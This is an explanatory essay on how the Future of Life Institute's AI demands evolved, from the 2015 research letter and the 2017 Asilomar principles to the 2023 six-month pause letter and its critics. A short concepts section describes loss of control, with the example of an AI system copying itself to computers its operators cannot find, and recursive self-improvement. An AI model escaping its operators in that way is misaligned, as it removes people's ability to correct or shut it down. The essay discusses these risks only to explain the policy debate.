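# The Future of Life Institute's policy demands, from the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles to a ban on superintelligence

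## The Future of Life Institute and how to compare its demands

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). It funds research, lobbies governments, produces films and publishes open letters. Its demands on AI have become much stricter. In 2017 it asked AI developers to cooperate on safety. In 2023 it asked them for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Since 2025 it has asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

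### Founders, purpose and size

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. Tallinn had co-founded Skype. Tegmark was a physics professor at MIT, and Aguirre was one at UC Santa Cruz. Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, and Chita-Tegmark was at Boston University. FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five people as its board in 2026, with Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair.

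From the start, AI was one of several subjects FLI covered. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a panel whose members covered synthetic biology, personal genetics and the economics of automation as well as AI and autonomous weapons. FLI still names three focus areas: AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In 2017 it campaigned for the United Nations treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, gathering support from 3,700 scientists in 100 countries. Biotechnology has received less attention. FLI worries about engineered pathogens and gene-editing experiments that go wrong, but its timeline for 2014 to 2024, *Our history*, contains no project on biotechnology alone. Some of its grants combine the three subjects. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announces an FLI grant to the Federation of American Scientists for work on how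 AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering and other security problems.

The wording of FLI's mission has also moved towards AI. The *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives FLI's purpose as steering "transformative technology" in general towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. The more recent *Frequently Asked Questions* singles out advanced AI and describes FLI as advocating "for a human future".

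Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the organisation at first, according to FLI's *About us* page. By 2026 it had 38 staff, 20 of them in policy, including a specialist in the security of computing hardware and an organiser who works with trade unions. It also employs a liaison to American religious groups. Spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Grants to other charities made up $26.7 million of the 2025 total, according to FLI's *Finances* page. Media and outreach cost $5.8 million, more than FLI spent on its own personnel.

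Nearly all of this money reaches FLI through the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The foundation accounts for $45.2 million of the $45.4 million in revenue in the audited *Financial Statements* for 2025. FLI traces its endowment to a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it accepts no donations from AI companies or governments.

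### The first approach to AI, in 2015

FLI began its work with AI researchers at a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, helped fund and organise the meeting. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) contains the programme. All three founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought the year before, sat on the scientific organising committee, as did senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. FLI kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

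One session covered how and when people might create human-level AI. Another, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered what people could do in advance to make a good outcome more likely if AI began to improve very fast. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at that session. The discussion panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. So the participants were considering extreme risks from the beginning, but nothing in the published session descriptions concerns slowing the research down.

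On 11 January FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It argued that AI's effect on society would grow because the technology was leaving the laboratory and becoming valuable, so that even small gains in performance were worth large sums and attracted more investment. Yet researchers had worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". The signatories recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, and they attached a document with examples in fields from economics and law to computer security. The letter's only "must", in "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", applies to the systems and places no duty on the people who build them.

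CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first to sign, and nearly 7,000 people had signed when *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter. The signatories included the DeepMind founders, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their signatures are weak evidence that they agreed about the danger. Nobody had to give anything up to sign, so someone who thought the risks remote could sign as easily as Yudkowsky did.

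Within days, Musk pledged $10 million. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him explaining that leading AI researchers had declared safety important and that he agreed with them. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. On 1 July FLI announced that it had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had recommended $1,186,000 towards this first round, which leaves a little under $6 million from Musk.

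In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) described some of the projects. Three teams would develop ways for AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. A group at Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions to humans, and a researcher at MIRI would study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Kumar also quoted Tallinn's comparison of advanced AI to a rocket, which has to accelerate first and then needs steering, but the comparison doesn't include slowing down or stopping.

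FLI's staff page still has a passage that closely fits this early approach. In it, FLI argues against trying to "impede the development of this new technology" and recommends becoming wiser in handling it, through safety research.

FLI did ask for one ban in 2015, on weapons. In late July the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented a second open letter, which over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped to organise it. The letter, which FLI hosts online, proposes "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". FLI thus had no objection to prohibition as such, but it wanted to forbid a particular military use of AI and did not seek to restrict the development of more capable AI.

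### Basic concepts

The January letter needed almost no technical vocabulary, but the later demands depend on several terms because restricting AI requires specifying which AI to restrict.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. People disagree about how wide that range is and how well the AI has to perform. A clear case would be a single system that could replace an accountant, a programmer and a legal assistant, and learn a fourth job as a new employee would.

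*Superintelligence* is a higher standard. A system would meet it if it outperformed the best humans at essentially every kind of mental work, including mathematics and negotiation. A chess program does not meet it, even though no human can beat a good one, because chess is a single task.

*Tool AI* is AI that is useful and may be powerful but stays under human direction because it is narrow, not autonomous, or limited in capability. For example, a biologist can enter a protein's sequence into a program that predicts its shape, then decide what to do with the result.

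A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, when FLI used it as the reference point for its pause letter. Newer models have since overtaken it, so a rule about "frontier models" covers different systems from year to year unless its drafters fix a threshold.

Drafters often look for that threshold in *compute*, the calculation that developers spend on training or running a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a company runs 10,000 such chips at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The training run then uses

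10¹⁵ × 10,000 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute cap is a legal limit on a total like this one or on the FLOP per second at which a model runs. Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is only a proxy, because developers with better methods can get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

Two further terms describe what the campaigners fear. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This would happen if, for example, a system copied itself to computers that its operators could not find, because the copies would keep running after the original was switched off. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. A model might discover a better training method, and its developers might use it to train a successor that discovers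 a better method still. The "intelligence explosion" of the Puerto Rico programme is the extreme version. Recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control if each round is faster than the one before, because people would have less and less time to test a system before the next one arrived.

### Five questions for every demand

Two calls to "stop" AI can have little in common. Five questions bring out the differences.

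One way to compare the demands is by whom they address. A company can agree to a request on its own, a legislature has to pass a law, and a treaty needs agreement among several states that may distrust one another.

The demands differ in what they would stop, which may be a capability such as superintelligence, training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or a use such as weapons.

For how long? A pause has a stated length. A conditional prohibition has no end date and lifts only when stated conditions are met.

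Restrictions differ in what would end them. A pause can end on a set date. A conditional prohibition needs a release condition, which must be met before the prohibition ends, and someone with the authority to decide whether it has been met. If nobody could ever show that the condition had been met, the ban would in effect be permanent.

One way to compare the demands is by who would enforce them. Enforcement includes verification, which is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Without verification, a developer who stops cannot know whether its rivals have stopped too.

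For the January 2015 letter the answers are brief.

| Question | The open letter of January 2015 |
|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | AI researchers, by implication; it makes no request to governments |
| What is to stop? | Nothing; the signatories ask for additional research |
| For how long? | Does not arise |
| What would end the restriction? | Does not arise |
| Who enforces it? | Nobody; researchers join in voluntarily, and grants give them a reason to |

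The answer to "What is to stop?" is already different for the July letter on weapons, although FLI's view of AI research had not visibly changed in those six months. Each set of answers describes one demand, and an organisation can make several demands at once.

### The eight cases

FLI made six of the demands below. The last two entries are attempts by other people to turn a ban into a law or a treaty.

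1. January 2017: the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles for beneficial AI that came out of FLI's second AI conference.
2. March 2023: an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.
3. Late 2024: opposition to a race between the United States and China, and to a government "Manhattan Project" for AGI.
4. March 2025: *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's proposal for limits on AGI and a plan for tool AI.
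5. October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a conditional prohibition.
6. March 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition's programme for keeping humans in charge of AI.
7. By 2026: legislators' bills to ban superintelligence.
8. Late 2025: MIRI's draft of an international treaty against superintelligence.

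## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. FLI drafted them with the attendees of its second AI conference, held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some of them concern competitive races, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, which FLI's later campaigns also address.

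### The conference

The programme and guest list appear in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*. After a workshop for researchers with FLI grants, the organisers gave half a day each to economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

Senior people from most of the leading AI companies attended, including all three DeepMind founders. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, which was then about a year old; Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Other guests included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu. Yudkowsky also attended, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch.

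IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study by two Canadian academics, put it at over 1,000. That must be a mistake, because FLI's own guest list has fewer than 160 names.

On the Saturday afternoon, Musk, Bostrom, Russell and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were among those who discussed what would follow if people built human-level AI. A second panel, with Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg, discussed how to prepare for it. The organisers described that panel as a "technical research agenda", much as they had framed the problem in Puerto Rico.

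### Drafting and voting

The organisers described their method in FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They first went through existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They merged the items that overlapped and surveyed the guests, who suggested changes and further principles. At Asilomar, small groups worked through the revised list. These groups added several principles and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one, so the organisers finally surveyed all the guests on every version. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final list. FLI's account doesn't include the length of the first list or the proposals that failed.

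A 90% approval threshold favours statements that few people oppose. If 150 people answered the last survey, 16 objectors could have blocked a proposal. The conference programme lists 19 speakers with posts at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Baidu or Microsoft. Voting together, they could have blocked any limit on their own work. It is unknown whether anyone proposed one.

In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the conference lunch, which he attended, where the tables debated the principles' wording. He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes at the exercise while others got heatedly involved, and by his girlfriend's account a few tables nearly came to blows. He admired how well the conference had persuaded everyone that everyone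 else valued safety research, whether or not they really did. If he was right, the 90% figure may overstate how much the guests agreed.

### What the principles ask for and what they permit

FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) assumes that AI development will continue. Its preface promises "amazing opportunities" from AI's "continued development" under the principles. Most of the principles contain the word "should", and only three, on privacy (13), risks (21) and recursive self-improvement (22), contain "must".

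Two principles deal with relations between developers. Principle 4, Research Culture, recommends "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers, but doesn't assign anyone to create it. A laboratory that kept a particular result secret would not clearly be in breach. Principle 5, Race Avoidance, specifies who should act: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Despite its title, it permits racing. Two companies could each try to build AGI first, as fast as they could, and still comply as long as neither skimped on safety. Skimping would also be hard to establish, since the principles contain no safety standards and nobody has the job of writing any.

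The phrase "arms race" appears only in principle 18: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The principle is presumably addressed to governments. It doesn't cover a race between companies or countries to build the most capable general AI. It is also milder than the July 2015 weapons letter, which proposed a ban, because governments could avoid a race and still own the weapons.

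Under principle 16, Human Control, humans should decide "how and whether" to hand decisions over to AI systems. The word "whether" allows them to refuse. But the principle doesn't specify which humans should decide. If a chief executive chooses to hand a company's research over to an autonomous system, the principle is satisfied even if the rest of the public would have refused.

Principle 19, Capability Caution, states that because experts disagree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do. It doesn't restrict what anyone can build, but it made at least one signatory uneasy. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with the wording but thought it implied that superhuman AI was close. He worried more about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher,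 wanted to go further and prepare for the most capable AI possible, as cryptographers prepare for the worst attack.

According to principle 20, Importance, advanced AI might profoundly change the course of life on Earth, and people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Principle 21, Risks, is similar but more strongly worded. Efforts to plan for and reduce AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Neither principle assigns the planning to anyone. Under these two principles, a developer may take any risk as long as someone makes a proportionate effort to reduce it.

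How large an effort is proportionate? Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, raised this problem in an interview with FLI, Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*. Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of only 0.000001%, or 10⁻⁸. With 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is

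10⁻⁸ × 7,500,000,000 = 75 lives,

which would justify a modest safety programme. Now suppose that extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ people from being born, and that their lives count too. The expected loss rises to 100 million, and almost no precaution looks excessive. Lin feared that large numbers of this kind would "break the math". The principle therefore fits very different policies, depending on how likely people think a disaster is and whom they count among its victims.

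Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, has the strictest wording. It says that systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It does not specify the measures or who imposes them. It also assumes that developers may build such systems, since a prohibited system would need no control measures. The word "designed" narrows the principle's scope. If researchers used several ordinary programs to speed up their work on the next model, they could argue that they had designed none of them to improve itself.

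Principle 23, Common Good, is the only one that mentions superintelligence by name. People should develop it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of humanity "rather than one state or organization". This condition concerns whom superintelligence serves, so it presupposes that someone may build it. Under the principle, a company that sincerely meant to benefit everyone could start building it immediately. Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious principle and expected trouble over whose ethics would count as shared.

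### The signatories

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to CSER (2017), whose researchers and advisers helped draft them. The total has since reached 5,720. The page with the principles also includes an earlier count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about two thirds of the signatories were then from outside the field.

FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI as endorsers of the principles. It names Hassabis, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple and Musk, among others. Francesca Rossi and Guruduth Banavar of IBM also signed. FLI acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Signatories did not have to report to anyone or change any project.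 They also signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature could not bind Google, which owned DeepMind.

The occasion for that announcement was a resolution, ACR 215, in which California's legislature endorsed the principles. The state senate passed it unanimously. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who had led the effort, said it would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI. Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's work on AI policy, said that the world needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". A text that can serve both purposes doesn't ask much of anyone who is racing. (Relations between FLI and the companies whose staff signed later became much worse.)

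### Doubts about cooperation

FLI published a series of articles on individual principles during 2017. In the August article on Race Avoidance, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), several academics discussed whether cooperation could hold. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought cooperation would be hard to achieve among teams racing to finish a product, and "quite difficult to police" except by people accepting the principle. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, expected problems from countries or corporations with "a stake in secrecy".

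Acceptance might not be enough. Suppose two companies are equally close to building a valuable system, and each could spend six months testing it first. If both test, each has an even chance of winning. If only one does, it loses. If neither does, the chances are even again, but the winner's system is untested. Unless a company fears an accident enough to accept defeat, it does better to skip the tests whatever its rival does. Both might prefer that everyone test, but neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to test when it can't check.

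Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, attributed corner-cutting to selfishness. He thought the only reason to race at the expense of safety is the belief that you will get a disproportionate share of the benefits. Musk gave a different reason in a recent remark quoted in Conn's article, saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor who is racing will crush one who isn't. If Greene is right, a statement of principles might do some good by appealing to conscience. On Musk's account, even an unselfish company has to keep up, and it could slow down safely only if something made its rivals slow down too.

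The most hopeful contributor was John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE, who argued that careful work on safety leads to better products and more trust. If so, companies would cooperate out of self-interest. But a company can improve its own product without helping rivals make theirs safe, so his argument supports safety work more than cooperation.

Lin thought a culture of cooperation had to come first. In his full interview, four months earlier, he had explained why he expected that to be difficult. Doctors, lawyers and architects have licences and required training, so it is possible to set a professional code and know whom it covers. AI had neither, and anyone who could program could take part. Lin said that principles were "much better than nothing" but that people who relied on them as the main defence would be "in for a rough ride".

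According to the Slate Star Codex account, the political scientists and lawyers at Asilomar worried that two teams equally close to superintelligence would both skip safety testing if the first to finish gained a large advantage. They saw this as a reason for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. The guests, mostly Americans and Europeans, also realised that they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. The principles, however, come no closer to calling for government action than principle 3, which recommends "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers.

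### Criticism and the organisers' answer

Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI safety whom FLI had invited to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, refused to sign. He explained why in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 1 February 2017). Because people's values conflict, he wrote, a principle that AI should conform to human values doesn't settle whose values prevail. The public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities reasonably, and he saw little support for that trust in history. He approved of principle 18 but objected that arms races in economics and politics could also do great harm.

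Hibbard instead proposed requiring developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He expected some to hide what they were doing, as Volkswagen had hidden the software it used to cheat on emissions tests, so he wanted governments to look for undeclared systems as they look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He argued that advanced AI could be detected by its heavy use of processors, network capacity and electricity, and by its need for data about the world. Hibbard proposed this form of verification within a month of the conference, so the principles did not lack an enforcer simply because no one in 2017 could think of one.

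Seven years later, Blue and Hogan's main complaint was also the narrow choice of authors. They argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build AI decide which risks the public should discuss, and that voluntary principles helped companies keep control of the rules. The guest list largely supports their first point, although lawyers, economists and human-rights campaigners also attended. Their claim that much of the conference concerned "ways to circumvent regulation" doesn't fit the programme, in which the session on law covered how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

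The organisers hoped the principles would supply "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", according to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and had never presented them as rules. FLI invited disagreement on its website and itself published the doubts of Weld, Lin and others. Toby Walsh, who had presented the weapons letter with Russell, called the principles "just a start". This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, because a text meant to open a discussion can leave its terms unsettled, but it doesn't address Hibbard's complaint about who had attended the conference.

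### Were the later demands already there?

FLI has linked the Asilomar principles to its later campaigns. Its March 2023 letter quoted principle 20, on care and resources, and argued that the necessary planning was not happening. Principle 21 could also support stronger demands over time, because the "commensurate" effort it calls for depends on the size of the danger. Someone who accepted it in 2017 and thought the danger small could have been content with research grants. If the same person later came to think the danger large and near, that effort might include a halt.

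The five questions show how much such a person would have to add.

| Question | The Asilomar AI Principles |
|---|---|
| Whom do they address? | AI researchers and developers in some cases; in others nobody in particular |
| What is to stop? | Corner-cutting on safety, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and superintelligence built for one state or organisation |
| For how long? | No period |
| What would end the restriction? | Nothing; these are standing norms |
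| Who enforces them? | Nobody |

Principle 23 is the best evidence of continuity between the Asilomar principles and FLI's later demands. Under it, people should build superintelligence only if a certain condition is met, so it is in form a conditional prohibition, like the one FLI called for in 2025. The conditions are very different, however. The 2017 condition was the developer's purpose, which a developer can announce on the first day and outsiders can hardly check. In 2025 FLI wanted broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe, along with strong public support, and no company can supply either by itself. The fears behind the later demands were already present at Asilomar, but the principles set no limit on capability and no deadline, and they gave nobody the power to make a developer wait.

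FLI had a precedent for stronger action in Asilomar's own history. As Blue and Hogan recount, a committee of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg called in 1974 for a moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on the conditions for lifting it. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions into guidelines for the research it funded. The biologists had paused their work until they agreed on rules, whereas FLI published its principles while AI development continued and didn't ask developers for a moratorium until six years later.

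## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more capable than any language model the public had used before. In an open letter dated 22 March, FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Until then, FLI had asked developers of general AI to add safety research and to cooperate, but had not asked them to hold back any work.

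FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign, whereas the guests at Asilomar had debated and voted on every principle. Somebody leaked the letter early, and people maliciously added false names to the list. Platformer, in *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, called this an embarrassment for a group worried about deception by AI. FLI tightened its checks and now lists 31,810 signatures.

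### What FLI asked for

FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes the Asilomar principle on "commensurate care and resources" and says that nobody is following it. The principles had allowed companies to race as long as they didn't cut corners on safety, but the letter calls the race itself dangerous. It also says that decisions about automating work or risking loss of control must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", whereas the Asilomar principle on human control would have allowed a chief executive to make those decisions alone.

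The pause was to cover the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). FLI answered that compute is a good proxy and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company knew where such a threshold would lie.

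In April, FLI published an estimate that GPT-4 used about eight times the compute of the next largest model and about seventy times that of GPT-3. If that was right, every developer except OpenAI could have trained a model with several times as much compute as it had ever used without breaking the pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a post on the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis's website, similarly complains that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors, including firms whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. FLI thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it was answering a question about other countries.

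The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". These conditions addressed the distrust between competitors that had worried academics in 2017. FLI believed that the laboratories themselves wanted a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to continue. But the letter contained no method of verification. In April FLI recommended that governments monitor data centres and require chips that alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. No such system was in place in March 2023, so a company that announced a pause could hardly have proved that it was keeping it.

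The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not specify how quickly the laboratories had to act, which governments should step in, or under what law. But FLI was asking states to forbid some development of general AI, which it had not done in 2015 or 2017.

During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in criminal trials, and it is very demanding for systems that, according to the letter, not even their creators can understand or reliably control. FLI cites the OECD's AI principles as a legal precedent, but their requirement that systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" is a lower standard, which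 a new car meets even though some drivers will predictably die.

It is also unclear what would have ended the pause. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, but they also wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. If the laboratories had reached 22 September without any protocols, the six months would have been over, but under the confidence requirement they still could not have resumed. Within three weeks of the letter, FLI had moved towards the stricter reading. It told policymakers that it had asked for a pause until laboratories had protocols in place to ensure safety, which is a conditional prohibition.

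### Recommendations to governments

*Policymaking in the Pause*, which FLI published on 12 April 2023, contains seven recommendations to governments. FLI meant them to apply whether or not the laboratories paused.

The recommendation on compute comes closest to restricting training. An organisation that wanted access to large amounts of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment, with a plan for reducing the risks. Governments would monitor data centres, and sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were. FLI chose compute because governments can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because few companies supply advanced chips. The United States already required export licences for some of these chips, but it could not learn from the licences who was assembling the chips inside the country, and Chinese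 companies had got around the licensing rules by renting computers in the cloud.

FLI did not propose a compute cap. A developer with a satisfactory assessment could train a model of any size.

Most of the other recommendations apply once a model exists. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify general-purpose models before release. FLI adapted this scheme from the European Union's draft AI Act. The United States had only a voluntary framework, under which a company could accept the risks it created for other people. National AI agencies would set the threshold for oversight, require impact assessments and enforce the rules.

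Developers of general-purpose AI would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. If a developer had authorised another company to use its model, both could be liable. For example, if a clinic had the developer's permission and used a general model to give medical advice, an injured patient could claim the full damages from either the clinic or the developer.

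FLI also wanted hidden markers in models so that owners could trace leaks, standards for identifying AI-generated content, laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and more public money for safety research. It estimated that about 100 researchers worked full-time on AI safety, while private investment in AI was nearly $100 billion a year, but conceded that its count of researchers was probably too low.

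FLI acknowledged that governments might not manage all this in six months. It described a pause as a way to "hold the moving target still" while they began. This goal is more modest than making the next generation of models safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and it depends more on legislators than on laboratories.

### Why experts signed

That spring two MIT students asked early signatories why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study for a university course. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, from retired academics to company heads. Those without time for an interview could fill in a form. The students let interviewees approve how the study represented them.

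Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about, so they did not share FLI's main worry. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong but expected the letter to have a public impact.

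They hoped to influence other people instead. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, would have done a lot to persuade even one person to take the risk more seriously.

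Their worries included propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, the treatment of low-paid data workers and the power of a few companies. They also wanted very different rules. Koppel opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be too much. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. But Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, did not want regulation to inhibit research, and Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

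The sample is small and far from random. MIT is over-represented, three quarters of those contacted did not contribute, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. So it can't show how many of the 31,810 signatories expected a pause or feared extinction. But early expert signatures gave the letter much of its credibility, and the interviews are good evidence that signing often meant less than full agreement. FLI also said that not all the signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

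### Objections from three sides

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who published under an altered name. On 31 March the four responded with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Fox Business quoted it in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the harms are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate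 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Bender also argued that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are.

FLI replied that present and future harms are not mutually exclusive, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. On the charge of hype, FLI said it was assuming that AGI was possible and might arrive sooner than many expected, and granted that it could be wrong. Many signatories had signed because of the harms that Bender and her colleagues described, which also supports FLI's reply. But the critics are right about the pause itself, which would have left every existing product in use. It would not have helped people whom biased systems were already treating unfairly, and only the audits, liability and disclosure rules could have done so.

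In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that FLI was asking for far too little. He did not sign FLI's letter, although he thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Those 30 years would be sixty times the length of FLI's pause. Researchers also could not learn from a failure, because in his view the first serious one would kill everyone.

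He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the compute used in training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. He also thought they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

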